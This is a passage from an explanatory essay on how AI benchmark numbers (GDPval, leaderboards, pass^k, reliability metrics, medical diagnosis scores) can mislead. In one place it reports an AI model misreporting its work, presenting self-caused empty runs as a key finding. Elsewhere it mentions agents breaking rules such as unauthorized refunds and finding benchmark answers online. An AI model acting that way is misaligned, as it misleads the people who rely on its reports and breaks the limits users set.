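A year before the book study, a largely overlapping team reported a result that sounds far better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or a sentence or two. About 70% of the time, labelers preferred summaries from the larger of the two main models to the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that users had added to their own posts.

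Some of that advantage came from length, because the labelers tended to like longer summaries and the model had learned to write them. Correcting for length lowered the preference to about 65%. By the arithmetic above, that would still put the model's average about half a standard deviation above the human average.

OpenAI's Reddit model, which had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), beat humans most of the time, while its largest book model, which was newer and had 175 billion, matched them 5% of the time. Books are much harder to summarize than Reddit posts, which explains part of the gap. The human summaries were also very different. In the book study, trained labelers wrote them after reading the whole book. On Reddit, ordinary users wrote them as a line added to a post, and Wu and colleagues later wrote that these lines were often not good summaries.

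Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem with a standard collection of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written reference summary. Someone could therefore have claimed that a program that copied those three sentences beat humans at summarizing the news. OpenAI acknowledged the issue when it announced the Reddit results, writing that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because the reference summaries were not as good as they could be.

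In the same study, labelers gave a perfect 7 to 45% of the model's Reddit summaries and to 23% of the summaries users wrote themselves. The 45% needs the human figure for comparison, because on its own it could suggest that the model fell short more often than not.

### Clinical summaries, and errors that readers miss

Medical summaries have a more demanding human baseline. In *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2024), ten physicians compared summaries by the best models with summaries by medical experts, for material such as radiology reports and patients' questions. They rated the model's summary as equivalent in 45% of comparisons, superior in 36% and inferior in 19%.

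A press release could truthfully say that the model was "as good as or better than experts in 81% of cases". Counted the same way, the experts were as good as or better than the model in 64% of cases. The two figures add up to 145% because both include the ties. The model came out ahead, but the 81% figure makes its lead look larger than it was.

Van Veen and colleagues also looked at errors by both the experts and the models. Among cases where the two summaries differed in completeness or correctness, physicians judged harm slightly more likely from the experts' versions (14%) than from the models' (12%). A reader who saw only the models' figure might have taken it as a good reason to keep them out of hospitals.

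Studies of how AI assistants handle news often lack a comparison with human work. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries checked around 3,000 answers from four popular AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major problem with accuracy in 20%. These rates are worrying for anyone who relies on the assistants, but the study did not put human-written answers through the same check, so it doesn't show whether a hurried journalist would have done better. The 45% also depends on how many kinds of fault the journalists checked for, since an answer counted as having a problem if it failed on any one of them.

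*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) includes a human comparison. It examines 4,900 summaries by ten models for one error, turning a limited finding into a broad one. For example, a summary might state that a drug is effective when the study reported only that it helped the patients in one trial. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Three of the models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases despite being asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

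Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, but the type of error still matters for interpreting human ratings. An overgeneralized summary can be clear and fluent, and a rater who hasn't studied the original closely may give it a high score. A model could therefore match humans on overall quality in most cases while overgeneralizing more often than they do.

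### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI now applies the same method of comparison to professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks would take an expert about seven hours on average. The paper's main results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, five per occupation.

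Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times. Three professionals from the relevant occupation judged each attempt. They saw the request, the background files and the unlabeled work of the model and a human expert, and ranked one above the other or called a tie. There were nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, and each took a grader more than an hour on average. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied.

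The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In the next sentence, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". Both could be true if the figures were counted differently, since a model can win five out of nine comparisons on most tasks and still lose most comparisons overall if it loses heavily on the rest. But a journalist could report either "just under half" or "just over half" from the same paragraph. Gizmodo wrote that the leading models were "already closing in" on the quality of human experts.

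When a score counts ties as well as wins, a model that equals a professional scores above 50%. If graders call 10% of comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win 45%, so both would score 55%. In general, the score for equal quality is 50% plus half the share of ties. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate, which leaves ties out, and a rate of wins plus ties. The same model can therefore be below 50% on the first and above 50% on the second.

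Two human graders agreed on which work was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with humans 66% of the time. Presentation seems to have influenced the graders. Claude did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions but often lost because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that neat formatting might win points even where the content was no better.

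Scores have since risen a great deal. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, the company gave these rates of wins or ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If ties were rare, the overlap arithmetic would put GPT-5.5's average almost one and a half standard deviations above the professionals' average. Small differences in the table are less informative. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder questions, scored 2.6 points lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5. With 220 tasks, each score would have a standard error of more than 2 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

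OpenAI's more recent announcements do not continue this series. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead uses GDPval-AA, a variant run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that scores models in Elo points, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 254 points means that graders would prefer the newer model's work about 81% of the time. These scores compare the models with each other but not with professionals. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its next major model, gives no GDPval score, as the business news site EconoTimes also noted in October. The 84.9% from April is therefore the latest figure from OpenAI's launches that compares a model directly with human experts.

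### How bad the losses are

A win-or-tie rate treats every loss alike, whether the work is a slightly dull slide deck or a spreadsheet that would bankrupt the client. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals how serious the failures were in work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human expert.

The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. In about 23% of ratings, the new graders disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and catastrophic in about 3%. The catastrophic category covered harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.

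GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons. If we apply the severity ratings to that share, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and a little under 2% was catastrophic. Someone who gave it one such task every working day would get a catastrophic result roughly every 11 weeks. We can't say whether a human professional would do better, because the experts' losing work was not rated in the same way.

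We can't tell from the higher scores of 2026 whether such failures have become rarer. A model that wins or ties 84.9% of the time loses 15.1% of the time, and those losses could all be minor shortcomings or all be disasters. Minor shortcomings seem much more likely, given the results for GPT-5, but a buyer worried about disasters would need new severity ratings to be sure.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) converts the win-or-tie rate into money by giving a model a task's full dollar value if it wins or ties and nothing if it loses. The paper describes this rule as conservative, since work that loses narrowly may still be useful. But the rule is generous to catastrophic work, such as a dangerous recommendation, which can cause large losses yet counts as zero. The study also used an AI model as its judge, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) in a check. With so few comparisons,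 the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 85%.

### What the rate means for a buyer

A share-of-cases figure is most useful when someone will check every output and redo the bad ones. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the savings for this arrangement. Let *H* be the time a human expert needs for the task, *R* the time to review the model's work, *M* the time the model takes and *w* its win rate. If the expert tries the model once and does the task personally whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

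*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On the 220 tasks, the human's working time *H* averaged 404 minutes and the review time *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expert's expected time was about 360 minutes. The model produced its work 90 times as fast as a human, but an expert using it would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without it. The break-even win rate is about *R*/*H*, or 27%, so the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the same review time, the expert would finish about 2.3 times as fast as without AI.

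The researchers also calculated a speedup of 1.39 times for an expert who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough. This assumes that each attempt has the same 39% chance of success on every task, like Agent B in the earlier example. If GPT-5 were more like Agent A, which always fails on the same tasks, the expert would spend hours reviewing attempts that had no chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues thought their estimate was too pessimistic, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. They also noted that none of these calculations accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

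### Why 50% is not half of all jobs

A GDPval score measures how often graders prefer one piece of work to another. A score of 50% doesn't show that AI can do half of all jobs, or half of the work in them, because either conclusion would require several more steps of inference.

The benchmark covers only part of the economy. OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Within those occupations, it left out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on personal data, on a company's own software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. A model could score 100% on the remaining tasks without being able to do the rest of the job.

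The tasks are also better defined than much real work. Each prompt explains what the client wants and provides the necessary files, whereas employees often have to find out what is wanted and locate the files themselves. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

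Each task has equal weight in the GDPval score, regardless of how long it takes. Models had their highest win rates on tasks of up to two hours, and the rates declined as tasks got longer. If a job consists of a one-hour task and a nine-hour task, a model that can do only the first can do 50% of the tasks but only 10% of the work measured in hours. The score also doesn't reflect how often people perform the tasks, because GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it.

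A different selection of professional tasks can give a very different figure. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, November 2026) released a benchmark on which the best model scores just 12%. They deliberately concentrated on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. This doesn't contradict GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval, since the tasks and scoring differ, but it does show that neither number is *the* share of professional work that AI can do.

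There is some evidence on whether GDPval scores relate to how people use AI at work. OpenAI economists compared 19 types of business department, including research, engineering and sales. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their use to OpenAI's most advanced models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains would account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of zero is within the margin of error.

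## What averages hide across tasks and repeated runs

Most leaderboards rank AI models by their mean score over all the tasks in a benchmark. A mean is harder to manipulate than a best case, because every failure lowers it. But the model with the highest mean can still score lower than the second-ranked model on most tasks, and an agent with a high mean may fail a task that it completed on an earlier run.

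### When the leader loses on most tasks

Developers often call the model with the highest mean "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take this phrase to mean more than a higher average. They assume that the lead is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks, and that it would still lead if the benchmark's designers had left out a few of them. Oh tested each assumption with a standard statistic, calculated from the gaps between two models' scores on each task:

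- The effect size, or Cohen's *d*, is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks. The leader fails at 0.2 or less.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader does better. The leader fails at 60% or less.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove to wipe out the lead. The leader fails at 20% or less.

Suppose Model X beats Model Y by 20 points on one of ten tasks and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. X's mean is 1.1 points higher, so it ranks first. But its win rate is 10%, removing the task it won reverses the ranking, and the effect size is about 0.17, so X fails all three tests. If X had won every task by about a point, its lead would be nearly the same, but X would pass all three tests.

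Oh compared the leading models in pairs, usually the top 20, on ten public leaderboards. Pooling the published rates gives 1,702 pairs, of which about 52% failed at least one test. The rate varied widely, as six of the ten leaderboards show:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% |
| LiveBench (language tasks) | 21 | 44% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% |
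| TabArena (yes-or-no predictions from data tables) | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute errors) | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared errors) | 72 | 75% |

Oh's headline figure of more than half is therefore an average that hides variation between leaderboards. On both general language-model leaderboards, most pairs passed every test. The ten leaderboards also include three versions of TabArena and two of TSFM-Bench, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and datasets and differ only in the error measure. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the largest ones, so one unusual dataset can decide the ranking.

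On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where the first two scores differed by less than a tenth of a percent. Oh found similar failure rates with 7 of the exam subjects as with all 57. This is partly because all three test statistics are ratios that stay about the same when designers add more tasks of the same kind. They measure how uneven a lead is, and an uneven lead can still be real. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common check of whether one model tends to score higher across tasks. Since 39% of all pairs failed at least one of Oh's tests, at least 14% must have both differed significantly and failed one of those tests.

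Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models but denies that they justify a general claim of superiority. Someone who chose a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score could end up with a model that is weak at chemistry. Practitioners might object that they only want the model that does best on average, and the mean is enough to find it. Oh writes that authors who think only average performance matters should say so explicitly.

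Oh is right about how to word a claim, but the objection has some force for choosing a model. A user who did all ten tasks in the example equally often would get more points from Model X, even though X wins only one of them. Win rates leave out the size of each win, so they can mislead too. A user who does only two or three of the tasks needs the scores on those tasks, which neither the mean nor Oh's statistics provide.

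### High averages with no finished task

Graders can also give partial credit within a task, so a model can earn a high average without finishing anything to the standard an employer would require. Epoch AI graded this way in October 2026, when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

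In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged the models by the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. At 65%, according to the paper, Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

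*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the lower contractor standard on one task, analyzing a data center.

A journalist could therefore write that Claude meets 82% of Epoch's requirements or that it can't do any of Epoch's tasks. Both can be true, as a rough calculation shows. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, that falls to about 1%. To finish half of such tasks, the model would need about a 93% chance on each requirement.

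Real requirements differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of the requirements and still have a false conclusion.

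The count of zero finished tasks leaves out a basic chart-making task. Epoch had dropped it from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will make models look further from automating the job than they are.

### When the wording changes the answer

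A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording, but users ask for the same thing in many ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewording questions in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, using six benchmarks and more than 20 models, most of them small or no longer current. They had a language model rewrite each question and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with these judgments on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked.

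The researchers define a question's "accessibility" as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across a benchmark. On MMLU, the median model got 37% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the figure was 55%.

Some of those answers would have changed even if the researchers had repeated the question word for word. To isolate the effect of wording, they compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. With the small model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. A pass^k figure from repeated runs of a single wording will therefore tend to overstate how reliable a model is for people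 who phrase their questions differently.

Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within 2 points. In 53% of pairs, one model was better if one success in five wordings was enough, and the other was better if all five had to succeed. Such reversals are expected when averages are this close. With two wordings, the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two successes equals twice the average. So if two models have the same average, a model that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other.

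Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's Llama on MMLU, whose averages were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. Large reversals like this seem uncommon, but this one was not visible in the averages.

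### Estimating success on every run

Testers can estimate pass^k by counting combinations of runs, as they do for pass@k. If an agent succeeds in *c* of its *n* runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where the top of the fraction counts the groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. After eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. After nine successes it would be 50%, and after ten it would be 100%.

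These estimates vary widely for a single task, but they are correct on average. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on every run, they average 33%, which is 0.8⁵. The simpler estimate (*c*/*n*)^*k*, calculated from ten runs, would average 41%. The shortcut that underestimates pass@k therefore inflates pass^k, which makes agents look more consistent than they are.

When Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024, even agents built on the best models of the time, such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Average scores have risen a lot since then, but the gap between occasional and consistent success remains.

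The earlier figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, imply that if the Devstral-2 agent tried each software issue in five runs, it would succeed in some runs and fail in others on about 27% of the issues. The share is about 37% for the DeepSWE agent. Each of these issues could count as solved or unsolved depending on the run.

This variation also affects comparisons between agents. In a set of ten scores, the gap between the highest and the lowest is typically about three standard deviations, so the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed suggest a standard deviation of around 0.7 to 2 points for one run of the full benchmark. If two equally good agents did one full run each, their scores could easily differ by chance by 2 points for the steadiest configuration and by 5 for the most variable. A developer who compared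 single runs could therefore report a three-point improvement when the agent had not improved.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton University designed their 2026 study to measure differences between agents that a success rate does not show. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

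Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, introduced faults into the agents' tools and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups, which they based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be deadly:

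- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well the success rate holds up when wording, tools or data formats change.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorized refunds, and how serious the violations are.

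Their formula for outcome consistency is

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded at a task. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25, and the formula is equal to one minus the variance divided by that maximum. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1. Four successes or one gives 0.36, and three or two gives 0.04. An agent that always fails gets full marks, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from success.

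Because they rest on only five runs, the published scores are somewhat too high, especially for inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score zero, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because small samples tend to deviate from an even split.

An earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. In effect, it measured only the share of tasks with a unanimous result. In *New Paper*, an essay about that version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. With the corrected formula and newer models included, the range is 0.55 to 0.87. The two ranges measure different things, so the increase is not evidence that agents have improved.

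### Why safety is kept out of the average

The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because serious violations are rare, and good scores elsewhere would obscure them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They want people to treat safety as a requirement, whatever an agent's other scores.

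The safety score still involves averaging, because it is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On the dashboard, an agent with 79% accuracy broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and got a safety score of 0.97. An agent that caused the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks and no harm in the rest would score 0.99. Scoring safety separately prevents high consistency from offsetting harm, but a buyer would still need to see the individual violations.

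### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen steadily. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These are the dashboard's results for five of the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks:

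| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency overall | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to that of the best agents, because it failed most tasks every time. Average accuracy may not show how much an agent's outcomes vary between attempts at the same task. After a correction for the small number of runs, the scores of the two agents with accuracy of about 50% imply that two attempts at the same task would have different outcomes about 21% of the time for one agent and 28% for the other. For the most consistent agent in the study, the figure is about 8%.

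How small the overall gain in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. Reliability rose from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate, which cut the shortfall from perfect reliability by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. The error rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%. Reliability therefore improved less than accuracy by this measure, but more than the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 may suggest.

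Almost four fifths of that gain came from predictability. The study measures predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always says it is 95% sure will get a better Brier score simply by succeeding more often. Part of the improvement in reliability may therefore be the improvement in accuracy counted a second time.

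The individual metrics are more useful than the total for finding weaknesses. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but not always better at recognizing which tasks they had failed, which users need to know to decide what to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures.

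Rewording a request considerably reduced some agents' success rates, while technical faults rarely did. But the fault test may have been too easy. The researchers introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, but in their published code outline, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times for the agent. At the stated recovery rates, about one fault in ten would persist, so an agent would have to deal with a failure in only about 2% of its tool calls.

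Bigger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to bigger models having more ways to solve a problem. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also consistent, and full confidence in its answers is always justified.

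They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to last for the foreseeable future because developers keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B in the earlier example. An agent that is accurate on a benchmark can also do much worse when the wording changes slightly.

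The objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%, at least for outcome consistency. Because (2*p* − 1)² is convex, an agent with an average success rate of *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so agents can still differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. A buyer would learn little from a separate measure of consistency for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time.

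The severity of failures matters even at high accuracy. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy makes about ten mistakes daily, and the success rate doesn't show whether they are spelling errors or deleted records. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it, but they present this as an opinion and say they could be wrong.

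They also acknowledge that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They can't tell from their data whether this is right, because none of the agents they tested is anywhere near those levels.

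The study has other limits. It covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of operating software, and different software could produce a different pattern. With 26 τ-bench tasks, the choice of tasks alone could shift an agent's accuracy by about 9 points in either direction. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and it makes mistakes. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, for example on websites that had copied them, and blocked the routes they knew of before publishing the final results.

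The choice of metrics is partly subjective too. Consistency is valuable in an agent that processes refunds but a drawback in one that suggests ideas for stories. However, the researchers settled on their metrics before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they chose them to support their conclusion.

### Why rare failures are expensive to measure

Averages are popular partly because they take relatively few runs to estimate. With 1,000 independent runs, a tester can estimate a success rate of around 90% to within about 2 percentage points. Showing that an agent almost never fails takes far more runs.

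Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A hundred runs without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails less than about 3% of the time.

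| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed without any failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 |

One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a 99.9% success rate would then take around 4,700 runs. Comparing two agents takes even more, roughly 23,500 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.1% of the time and the other 0.2%.

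Checking the results may cost more than running the agent. If each result took an expert an hour to check, as in GDPval, 3,000 results would take about a year and a half of full-time work. An automated grader is cheaper, but its false alarms can outnumber the real failures. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time, 3,000 runs would include about three real failures, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of good results would add about 30 false alarms.

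Repeating the same tasks is also a poor substitute for testing new ones. Five runs at each of τ-bench's 26 verified tasks make 130 runs. If all were independent, having no failures would support a failure rate below about 2.3%. But if an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the tester has only 26 independent results, and the limit rises to about 11%.

Testing alone cannot show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Showing that an aircraft system meets the US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock. Engineers in safety-critical industries also analyze how a system can fail and estimate the probability of each type of failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet classified the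 ways AI agents fail, so nobody can make the same estimates for agents.

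## Medical AI: average accuracy and rare serious errors

An accuracy score counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as one error each. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain come to a clinic and 20 of them are having a heart attack. Two AI systems decide who needs urgent care, with these results:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions for the 980 patients without a heart attack | 931 (95%) | 882 (90%) |
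| Correct decisions for the 20 patients with one | 10 (50%) | 19 (95%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 49 | 98 |
| Missed heart attacks | 10 | 1 |

System C is 4 percentage points more accurate than the other system but misses ten times as many heart attacks. A program that sent every patient home would miss all 20 heart attacks, yet at 98% it would be more accurate than either system.

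Which system is better depends on how much worse a missed heart attack is than an unnecessary referral. If it is *w* times as bad, C's total harm is 49 + 10*w* and D's is 98 + *w*, so D does less harm when *w* is above 49/9, or about 5.4. Ranking the systems by accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad (*w* = 1), but most doctors would presumably put *w* far above 5.4.

An average also depends on which patients are in the test. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, an AI agent that diagnosed 574 hospital patients across eight diseases. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, but it got 98.6% of appendicitis cases right and only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Appendicitis patients made up about a quarter of the total. If the average gives each patient equal weight, MIRA's accuracy on the other seven diseases was about 85%, and it would probably be lower on a ward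 full of elderly people with pneumonia. Some of the apparent errors may not be MIRA's, because the study used the hospital's discharge codes as the correct answers and the records can omit things the doctors knew.

### How Microsoft's system reached 85.5%

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) could correctly diagnose "up to 85%" of a set of difficult published cases. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) described this as more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

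Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported the exact figure, 85.5%, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) series that teaches doctors through hard cases. They turned each case into an interactive exercise. It starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis.

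A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the original doctors never ordered a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A second model, the Judge, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the main disease is right and any missing detail would hardly change the treatment.

Errors by the Gatekeeper or Judge models could have distorted the results, so physicians checked samples of both models' outputs. The physicians flagged eight of 508 Gatekeeper responses as potentially problematic but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They disagreed with the Judge on five of 112 diagnoses, and thought it had been too strict in four of those.

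MAI-DxO is software that directs a language model. It has the model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis and keeping costs down. The researchers tested several configurations, mostly with OpenAI's o3 model:

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
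| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
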